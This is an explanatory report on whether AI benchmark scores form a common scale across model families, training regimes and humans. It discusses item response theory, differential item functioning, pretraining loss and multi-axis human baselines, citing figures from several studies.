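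Multidimensional IRT models each test-taker as having several abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes how it replaces an item's curve with a surface, so the chance of success depends on two or more abilities. In some tasks one ability can make up for another, as when someone recognises a person by voice instead of by face. In other tasks, lacking one ability is enough to cause failure.

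Zheng and Yang use a method of this kind before they test for DIF. They estimate the dimensions without information about model families, choose the number of dimensions that best predicts held-out answers, and then check whether family still makes a difference. They needed between 8 and 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark. They caution that some differences in capability may remain after this adjustment. The opposite error is also possible. With 128 dimensions, one could capture the effect of a family's training on leaked answers, and the analysis would then count that effect as an ability.

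## Whether the scale holds across model families

One model family can outscore another on a benchmark because its models are more capable, or because some of the items suit them better. To separate these explanations, Zheng and Yang looked for items with DIF between families and checked how models rank without those items. They used item-level results for up to 5,000 downloadable models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

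### Ranking models without the family-dependent items

The test has four steps:

1. Take the models from half of the accounts that uploaded them. Estimate their abilities on many dimensions, and measure how much easier or harder each item is for each family than those abilities predict.
2. Sort the items into groups with the same subject and similar difficulty. In each group, keep the half of the items that vary least between families.
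3. Weight the kept items so that each group counts as much as it did in the full benchmark.
4. Rank the models from the other accounts twice, on the full benchmark and on the kept items.

Zheng and Yang then swapped the two sets of accounts, so they never ranked an account's models on items chosen using that account's results.

Removing half of a benchmark's items can reverse the order of two models. In an invented example, a Llama model scores 61% on the kept half and 60% on the removed half, while a Qwen model scores 62% and 58%. The Llama model leads by half a point on the full benchmark, but the Qwen model leads by one point on the kept half.

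Ranking models on any half of a benchmark will reverse the order of some closely scored pairs by luck. To measure this, Zheng and Yang also ranked the models on 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were at most one percentage point apart.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on the kept items | Reversed on a typical random half | Difference in points |
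|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

In the first four benchmarks, the kept items reversed the order of more pairs of models than any of the 1,000 random halves did. On MMLU-Pro, the model with the higher full score led on the kept items in barely more than half of the pairs.

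The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched order.

WinoGrande is the exception. It has only 1,267 items, so a one-point lead amounts to about 13 answers, and even scoring on a random half of the items reverses the order of a third of the close pairs. Some items favoured particular families, with the same pattern in both sets of accounts, but this didn't affect the ranking more than chance would.

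### How much of the effect is due to families

Close pairs from the same family also reversed order more often than on random halves, by about 10 points in each of the four benchmarks. The kept items must therefore differ from the discarded ones in other ways too. Pairs from different families reversed more often still, by a further 6.7 to 18.0 points, which is 40% to 63% of the total effect.

Even that share is uncertain. When Zheng and Yang estimated abilities with a more direct statistical method, the total excess fell to 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 9.2 on MMLU and 12.0 on HellaSwag, but stayed high on MMLU-Pro, at 23.1. They didn't repeat the same-family comparison with this method. If the same-family excess stayed at about 10 points, it would leave nothing to attribute to families on BIG-Bench Hard or MMLU. The case for a family effect is therefore strongest on MMLU-Pro, which has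 the fewest close pairs.

It is also unclear whether the discarded items are unfair to some families or just measure different abilities. Zheng and Yang looked for discarded items that drew on nearly the same abilities as kept ones, so the two could be swapped. On MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, they found close matches for less than 0.3% of the kept items by weight. They also had two language models label the content of 250 family-dependent items and 250 similar items without strong DIF. None of ten features, including wordplay, factual knowledge and quantitative reasoning, reliably distinguished the two sets.

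No model family gained consistently from the change of items. Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU but lost 0.5 on HellaSwag. Combining many benchmarks should therefore cancel part of the effect, but not an advantage that recurs across benchmarks, such as Claude models' strength on agent tasks, which Epoch AI found in its second dimension.

### Answer format

The form of a benchmark's answers can also favour some models. Luo and colleagues studied this on BIG-Bench Hard by adding a map to an IRT model. Each AI model and each item has a position on the map, and an AI model is more likely to succeed on items close to it. In several tasks, items with the same correct answer clustered together. Among 250 navigation puzzles, for example, the 145 with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another.

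They then gave each model a separate adjustment for each of 41 correct answers, such as "Yes", "No" or "A". For the Phi and DeepSeek models whose totals were only 14 answers apart, the adjustments multiplied Phi's odds of success by 2.3 on average and divided DeepSeek's by 3.7. Leaving the adjustments out of the score moved Phi from 396th to 814th among the 1,348 models, and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

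The new ranks may not be more accurate. "Yes" items may require something that "No" items don't, and if so, leaving out the adjustment also removes some real ability. The ranks also depend on how the adjustment works. When Luo and colleagues let it differ between tasks, Phi came 615th and DeepSeek 229th, and leaving it out moved the median model only 22 places.

Models from one family can differ in the same way. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of a Mistral model that the same research group had tuned by different methods. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, one version got 109 right and the other 113. But the first did about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. Differences like these could explain some of the reversals within families.

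The scoring method affects these patterns. An evaluator can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the full text of each option. Luo and colleagues tried both on 18 downloadable models, using 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. With the same prompt, scoring by letter made items with the same correct answer cluster more strongly. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect clustering, the increase was 0.09 across all 18 models and 0.06 when one very small model was excluded.

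When the researchers reassigned the letters, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in only 19%, so they were not simply repeating one letter. However, the options stayed in the same order, so some models may have tended to choose a particular position in the list.

The scoring method made little difference to the overall ranking. The letter-based and text-based rankings of the 17 models correlated at 0.98, although a high correlation is easier to get when models vary this much in size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for the models' letter effects lowered the correlation to 0.88. Scoring the text is therefore a better way to find out how models rank without answer letters than making this statistical correction.

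### Different answers at equal accuracy

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA. They conclude that similar accuracy can hide large differences in how models reason.

This much disagreement is compatible with a single scale. Suppose two models have the same ability, with a 95% chance of success on half of the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, so both average 70%. If their successes are otherwise independent, exactly one of them will be right on about 30% of the questions. Both will be wrong on another 15%, and since MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, they will often choose different wrong answers. Total disagreement could exceed 40%, more than Yang and Wang observed among the top models.

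Yang and Wang point out that the disagreements are not noise, because the prompts were fixed and the models' outputs involved no random choice. The same models would disagree on the same questions if tested again. But a question may depend on one obscure fact that only one of the models learned, and the probabilities in an IRT curve partly represent scattered gaps like these. Disagreement counts against a common scale when it follows a pattern that carries over to other items or models.

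Zheng and Yang found a modest pattern of this kind. For each set of accounts, they listed the 20% of items with the most family DIF. Between 32% and 39% of the items on one list were also on the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Disagreement between capable models can still matter to users, because a researcher who switches models could reach a different conclusion. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using human graders' scores.

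### How large a lead has to be

These results support a coarse ranking across families. If one model is far ahead of another on a benchmark, removing the family-dependent items will rarely change their order. The results don't support ranking models by small differences, and even a difference well over one point can be too small. Among pairs of models up to five points apart on MMLU-Pro, 23.6% switched order on the items Zheng and Yang kept, compared with 4.5% on a typical random half. On HellaSwag, the figures were 7.4% and 2.2%.

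The high overall correlations come mostly from pairs that are far apart on the scale, but people comparing rival developers' leading systems usually care about pairs that are close together.

### Frontier models and long agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from downloadable models on older multiple-choice tests. Leading models now also work as agents on long tasks that aren't multiple-choice. Recent agent benchmarks test fewer models but show a similar pattern. Large gaps between models are clear, and the order near the top is unstable.

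In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 84 game-development tasks, giving each model 16 attempts per task. The five leading models, all from Anthropic or Google, had success rates between 50.6% and 51.7%. If a task counts as solved when a model succeeds in most of its attempts, 58 tasks were solved by at least one of the five models, but only 27 by all five. In simulations of five identical models, whose results differed only by luck, these numbers were typically 47 and 37.

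The differences depended partly on the kind of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models on tasks that required writing scripts, but eighth on tasks that only required changing the game scene. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fifth on the scripting tasks and first on the scene tasks. On the scene tasks, the five leaders were 12.5 points apart, compared with about 4 points for simulated identical models. These reversals among strong models are stable, so one number can't fully describe the models' abilities.

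Turkel and colleagues also estimated that 79% of the variance in ability was between developers rather than between versions of one developer's models. This is not evidence against a common scale, because one developer's models can be better than another's.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 long programming tasks, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to separate statistically. If a single scale described both models, they should do about equally well on every task. Even allowing for the variation between runs, the correlation between their task scores should be above 0.9, but it was 0.42.

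The larger gaps were clearer. Opus 5.5 beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points and did better on 82 of the 100 tasks. But even a large gap may not carry over to another benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 34.8 points below Opus 5.5 on these tasks, although the two were within a point of each other on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the change.

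An agent's tools may affect results much as answer format does in a multiple-choice test. Turkel and colleagues gave every model the same eight tools, which may suit some developers' models better than others. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave each model the kind of tools its developer uses, and they acknowledge that the tools could account for part of a gap between models.

Other results fit a single scale better. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten frontier models each tried 157 simulated planning tasks once. The best model solved 126, and the other nine together solved only 16 that it missed. A single scale predicts roughly this, since the strongest model should be able to do most of what the weaker ones can. Some of the 16 may have been luck, because each model had only one try at each task.

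*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used a one-dimensional IRT model to predict how new combinations of language model and scaffolding would do on SWE-bench Verified. The IRT model treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its language model and one for its scaffolding. It gave successful attempts a higher predicted chance of success than failed ones 93% of the time, compared with 85% for predictions based only on how often other agents solved the task. This is good evidence for a coarse scale of coding agents, but the paper did not test whether the remaining errors varied by developer.

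She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, found that a set of questions chosen to represent the full range of difficulty for one data-analysis agent also worked for five other families of agents. However, they compared families of agents, not the underlying models of different developers.

None of these agent studies tests for DIF between developers. Such a test needs many models from each family. Zheng and Yang required at least 20 in their main analysis, while Turkel and colleagues had 13 models from four developers. More attempts per task would measure each model more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether its developer's other models share its strengths. A developer's profile may also change with each release. In Turkel and colleagues' data, the Claude, GPT and GLM families each improved by about six points from an older model to a newer one, but on different kinds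 of work.

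## Whether the scale holds across training regimes

For some years, developers improved their models mainly through bigger pretraining runs. They then began adding a great deal of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models, a shift that *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits with producing OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. If these reasoning models share a scale with earlier models, a score of 145 should imply the same expected results for both kinds.

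### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

When training improves some abilities more than others, the meaning of a model's score changes. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's level by 15 ECI points on mathematics and coding tests and by 3 points on everything else. If mathematics and coding make up 60% of the evidence, the model's index rises by about 10 points. This understates the gain in mathematics and coding by about 5 points and overstates the gain elsewhere by about 7, so a user who relied on the index to choose a model for editing letters would overestimate its ability at that task.

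Real trends show some sign of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; the length of task that models can complete half the time; and an index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models predicted best.

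If reasoning models differed from other models only in ability, the gap between them on each test should be proportional to that test's loading. Three measures show a clear jump but the fourth, WeirdML V2, shows none, which suggests that something else changed too. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such limits. But the WeirdML V2 index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate jump could have gone undetected.

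### Reasoning time and tools

A reasoning model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses to answer. In OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from roughly 20% to 80% as the model used about a hundred times as much computing power. On the ECI's curve, such a rise can correspond to 13 or 35 points, depending on the benchmark's slope. The same network's position on the scale can therefore shift by about as much as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

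Even when every model gets the same reasoning allowance, their ranking can depend on its size, because some models gain more from extra reasoning than others. In an invented example, model P scores 60% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 65% with 100,000, while model Q scores 40% and 80%. P is ahead at the small allowance and Q at the large one. An evaluator can fit both results on one scale by giving each model a separate row for each allowance, but Q then has two capability scores instead of one.

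Extra time also helps more with some items than with others. A model can often solve a competition problem if it has long enough, but it can't work out the birth date of a minor composer by reasoning. A search engine makes the birth date easy to find but may help little with an original proof. Changing the time limit or the tools can therefore produce DIF even when the underlying network stays the same. Epoch's rule of keeping a model's best result on each benchmark causes a related problem, since it favours models that were tested at generous settings.

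### The general factor before and after reasoning models

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a change in the general factor. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, and had scores for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. He calculated the first component, which explained 90% of the variance, from the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

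Leaving out GPQA Diamond gave him 22 models with complete scores, which he divided by release date.

| Released | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component must cover at least a third of the variance, and with random scores it covers a little over 60% on average. The average correlation is not much more reliable. For a single pair of tests, a correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.98.

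The data are consistent with reasoning models having weakened the general factor, but there are not enough of them to show that it weakened, or by how much. Krakauer also suggests that a second factor appeared, separating deep search from broad recall, but says four models are too few to confirm it. His evidence is a second eigenvalue of 1.88, which would pass the Kaiser rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1. That value looks too high, because the eigenvalues of four standardised tests add up to 4, and a first component that explains 64% of the variance leaves only 1.44 for all the others together.

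The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly, because 12 points of the 28-point fall came between the second and third periods, before the reasoning models arrived. Krakauer associates the third period with competition among more developers and with new network designs.

Another result in the same study suggests that the scale does hold. Krakauer added the 22 models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the components at each step. The first component always explained more than 90% of the variance, ending at 93.3%. The weights of the four benchmarks stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, which he calls structural invariance.

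This evidence is also weak. Eighteen older models outweigh four new ones, and differences between old and new models strengthen every correlation. The weights could hardly have changed anyway, because their squares must add up to 1 and four strongly correlated tests will each get a weight close to 0.5. The factor was less stable with GPQA Diamond included. Adding DeepSeek V3 turned the factor's direction by 6.4 degrees, compared with a maximum of 0.57 degrees for the four benchmarks alone. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the final set turned it by almost as much, so the movement may reflect one unusual model.

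Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained among the five benchmarks after removing the general factor. They averaged −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation. But removing the common component from any five tests with equal weights and equal leftover variance forces an average of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, as if hard reasoning and routine execution formed two groups. When each period was analysed separately, however, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Neither period included more than eight models, so it is hard to tell whether the grouping changed or never existed.

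### Pretraining loss as another scale

Pretraining loss is a second candidate for a common scale, and it uses no benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take a text, look up the probability that the base model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

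If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, or 0.92. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. The text should be "held out" (not used to train the model), because otherwise the loss would partly measure memorisation.

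On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. It measured them all on one held-out set of its own code (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

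Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve. He also compared losses with scores on its internal capability index. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
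| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

Loss and the index rank the models in the same order within each training regime, but not across regimes. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a higher index than GPT-4o, and o3 is ahead of o1 on both measures, though only slightly on loss. However, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks below both reasoning models on the index. Two models per regime are too few to establish a rule, but one clear reversal is enough to show that loss can't substitute for the index when training methods differ.

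o3 scores 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with almost no difference in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores rise less, from 130 to 133 to 140. Most of that rise came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length.

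None of this shows that the index is unfair to either kind of model. Loss measures the base model before reinforcement learning, while the index measures the finished model. If the later training adds real ability, loss and the index should diverge even when every benchmark works the same way for both regimes. But the same figures could also appear if the later training had mostly prepared the models for the kinds of task in the index.

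#### More models on the same text

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared loss with the ECI in a larger group of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured every base model's loss on the same texts, all newer than any model's training data. He then predicted each finished model's ECI from its base model's loss and its own release date. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI.

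At equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the yearly progress of the best open-weight models over the same period. All 19 models reason at length, so even within that broad regime, the same loss doesn't correspond to the same score. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved besides pretraining, including any increase in training towards benchmarks.

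The two kinds of measure have recently diverged in the opposite direction. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ECI showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a benchmark score combines the quality of the base model with the gain from longer answers, and the mix can vary between models.

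### Why developers' losses are not comparable

OpenAI's figure of 0.904 cannot be used to compare its models with Anthropic's. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own private code. More repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model would get a different loss on each company's code. A company's models may also do better on code that resembles their training data, even if they never saw the test files.

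A second difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss per token is ln 16, or 2.77. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its loss per token is ln 4, or 1.39, even though both models predicted the word equally well.

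According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Comparing their loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look better than they are. Dividing the total loss over a passage by its number of characters corrects for this, because the number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared even though their levels can't. But slopes need the same correction, because splitting text into more tokens shrinks changes in the loss per token as well as the loss itself.

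Even one company's series can have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is concerned that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. He adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text.

These obstacles are practical. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for all leading developers. Ivanov has already done something similar for open-weight models, and found that web text, code and other material gave much the same results. Closed models are harder to test because developers would have to run the test on their unreleased base models.

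### Whether loss is the more basic measure

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence in current AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He thinks other methods mostly harness what that training produces. He expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from better prediction, so a benchmark index could miss them until someone writes a test for them. Prediction loss also doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks, and it remains informative after older tests become too easy.

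Some independent evidence supports this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perplexity predicted how base models would rank once they had all received the same preparation. Pachocki reports that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in writing. Written reasoning doesn't lower the loss, according to overfeed.news' account of his essay, so extra thinking time can't improve a weak base model's score on this measure.

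Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning. His second, as oaoage summarises it, is that a developer can move the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. (A third objection concerns the incentives that a limit on loss would create.)

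The second objection is stronger than it may first appear, because loss can get much worse while usefulness hardly changes. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it might still be extremely capable. This trick would be easy to spot, but subtler versions may be hard to tell from honest design choices.

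The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Larsen and colleagues list the challenges that Pachocki himself names, including comparison across developers and progress outside pretraining. Before further training, loss is the better candidate for measuring what a base model contributes. The case for a benchmark index is much stronger for ranking finished systems by what they can do today, since a measure that puts GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 leaves out most of the difference between them.

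### What a formal invariance test would need

None of these comparisons formally tests invariance between regimes. Krakauer's check on the benchmarks' weights comes closest, because it resembles a test of equal loadings. But he grouped models by date instead of training method, and he didn't test intercepts.

A proper test would need item-level answers from many models trained under each regime. Zheng and Yang wanted at least 20 models per family before they looked for DIF, and a comparison of regimes would need at least as many, preferably built on different base models. The two groups should also overlap in ability, because item estimates become unreliable when they don't. Every model would also need the same tools and reasoning allowance, or the test couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the set-up.

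The cleanest design would use matched pairs. Researchers could make two copies of several dozen base models, give both copies ordinary instruction training, and give one of them heavy reinforcement learning as well. Both copies would have exactly the same pretraining loss. If the extra training raised only general ability, the gain on each benchmark should be proportional to its loading on that ability. If coding and history had similar loadings, a large gain on coding with little gain on history would be evidence against equal intercepts across training regimes.

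Choosing the anchor items would still be difficult, because reinforcement learning might make almost any item easier for reasons other than general ability. Pure recall questions are one option, since practice on checkable problems teaches few new facts, but a model that thinks for longer may also recall more. Researchers could add an outside check by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models with the same index score on new tasks that no developer had been able to train for. If both groups did equally well, the score would probably mean much the same for each.

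Models trained with and without reinforcement learning are harder to compare at the top of the scale. The leading developers now use it in all their best models, so there are few strong models without it. The matched pairs would have to come mostly from smaller open-weight models, and the result might not hold for systems that have had far more of this training.

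## Whether people and AI systems can share a scale

AI models can take the same benchmarks in the same form, however developers train them. People are harder to compare with models. The clearest sign of this is that the easier test for people can be the harder one for models. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, crowd workers averaged 77%, and graduates in science and engineering scored 98%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Many AI models have instead scored high on GPQA and low on the puzzles.

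A stable reversal like this can't happen on a single scale. On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, a score of 98% corresponds to an ECI of about 164, just above Claude Fable 5. A score of 22% on GPQA Diamond would put the same kind of people below any model that does better than guessing.

The way these benchmarks' questions were chosen makes the contrast larger. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and ARC-AGI's puzzles are chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. On a wider set of GPQA questions, non-experts scored 43% in biology and 31% in chemistry, which is better than their 22% on GPQA Diamond but still far below the 67% and 72% scored by experts in those fields.

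### One scale with nine groups of people

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people on the ECI's scale. It collected 52 human baselines, each the score of a described group of people on one benchmark, and sorted them into nine categories. It then treated each category as a single test-taker alongside the AI models.

| Group | Baselines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 12 | 34.5% on MMLU |
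| Committees of average people | 5 | 94% on WinoGrande |
| Skilled generalists | 11 | 22% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committees of skilled generalists | 1 | 95% on PIQA (physical common sense) |
| High-school qualifiers | 1 | 53% on a practice AIME |
| High-school top performers | 4 | 93% on a practice AIME |
| Domain experts | 13 | 81% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committees of domain experts | 3 | 35% on FrontierMath |
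| Top performers | 2 | 90% on GeoBench |

To fit everyone on one scale, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, the test of predicting physical events from images. This removed the results that a single scale can't reproduce and lowered people's positions, because the remaining benchmarks suit AI models better. Keeping the puzzles and dropping the science exams would have raised people's positions. The data can't show which selection is right, and the lab itself thinks a single axis for people and AI is open to objection.

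### Four scales instead of one

The lab then kept all the benchmarks and gave every test-taker four abilities:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

Here g is the score from pure guessing, θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's loadings on them, and b is its difficulty.

Suppose a set of puzzles depends only on the first ability and a science exam only on the second. Questions on both tests have a loading of 1, a difficulty of 1 and no guessing. A person with abilities of 2 and 0 should then score 73% on the puzzles and 27% on the exam. A model with abilities of 0 and 2 should do the reverse, so two axes can reproduce the reversal that one axis can't.

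Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting never converged. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

There is little data for such a flexible model. Scores fill only 6% of the table, and the average test-taker has about six scores for estimating four abilities. Repeated runs of the fitting program produced two different sets of axes, so the lab added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second is that each new release in a line of models, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before. The runs still produced different axes with only the first assumption,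 but produced consistent axes with both.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. The lab compared them by summing the logarithms of the probabilities each gave to those scores. On this measure, four axes led one axis by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, and led three axes by 191. Dropping the two assumptions lowered the total by only 107, so the extra axes account for most of the gain. But human baselines are a small part of the table, and much of the gain may come from differences between AI models.

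| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
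| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests | Below people, but on old data |

The models' lead is clearest in science, where the lab puts the probability that they have passed each group at 85% to 95%. The best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81.2% for experts. On the chemistry part of WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons, the scores were 80.9% and 43.3%. The lab attributes this lead mainly to breadth of recall. The tests cover a whole field, and a chemist with a doctorate knows only part of chemistry. People's lead on the legacy axis means little, because the lab had no results for models newer than mid-2024 on the benchmarks that define that axis.

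On the other two axes, people's positions depend heavily on assumptions. The lab lists no human scores for the three benchmarks that define the agentic axis, so people's positions there must come from tests that depend partly on the same ability, and from the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists. The lab also has no expert scores on the three puzzle benchmarks. Its finding that experts still beat the best models at puzzles therefore comes mostly from generalists' scores and the same rule, as does its forecast that models will reach expert level on the puzzle axis by spring 2027.

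Four of the lab's ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. On average, they put people 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis, 1.6 higher on legacy question answering, 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence, and in almost the same place on science. On a benchmark with a loading of 1, a drop of 2.7 units can turn a score of 94% into 50%. Both sets of positions fit the data equally well. Models reach the level of expert committees on agentic work by mid-2027 in the six runs, whereas in the other four they are about to pass every human group on that axis but are still below the average person at puzzles.

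Even with four axes, the lab has to assume that each benchmark has the same loadings and difficulty for people as for models. It can't check this assumption from benchmark totals.

### The case against giving AI systems human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to assuming without evidence that a human test measures the same trait in an AI. They compare giving an AI such a test to putting a pulse monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Psychologists choose a test's items and set its scoring using a particular population of people. For a test-taker outside that population, the items may relate differently to the trait, or the trait may not exist in the same form.

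Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire as their worked example. They compared answers from 470 people with answers from GPT-4, which took the questionnaire 100 times. The statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation for people and 6% for GPT-4. They had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

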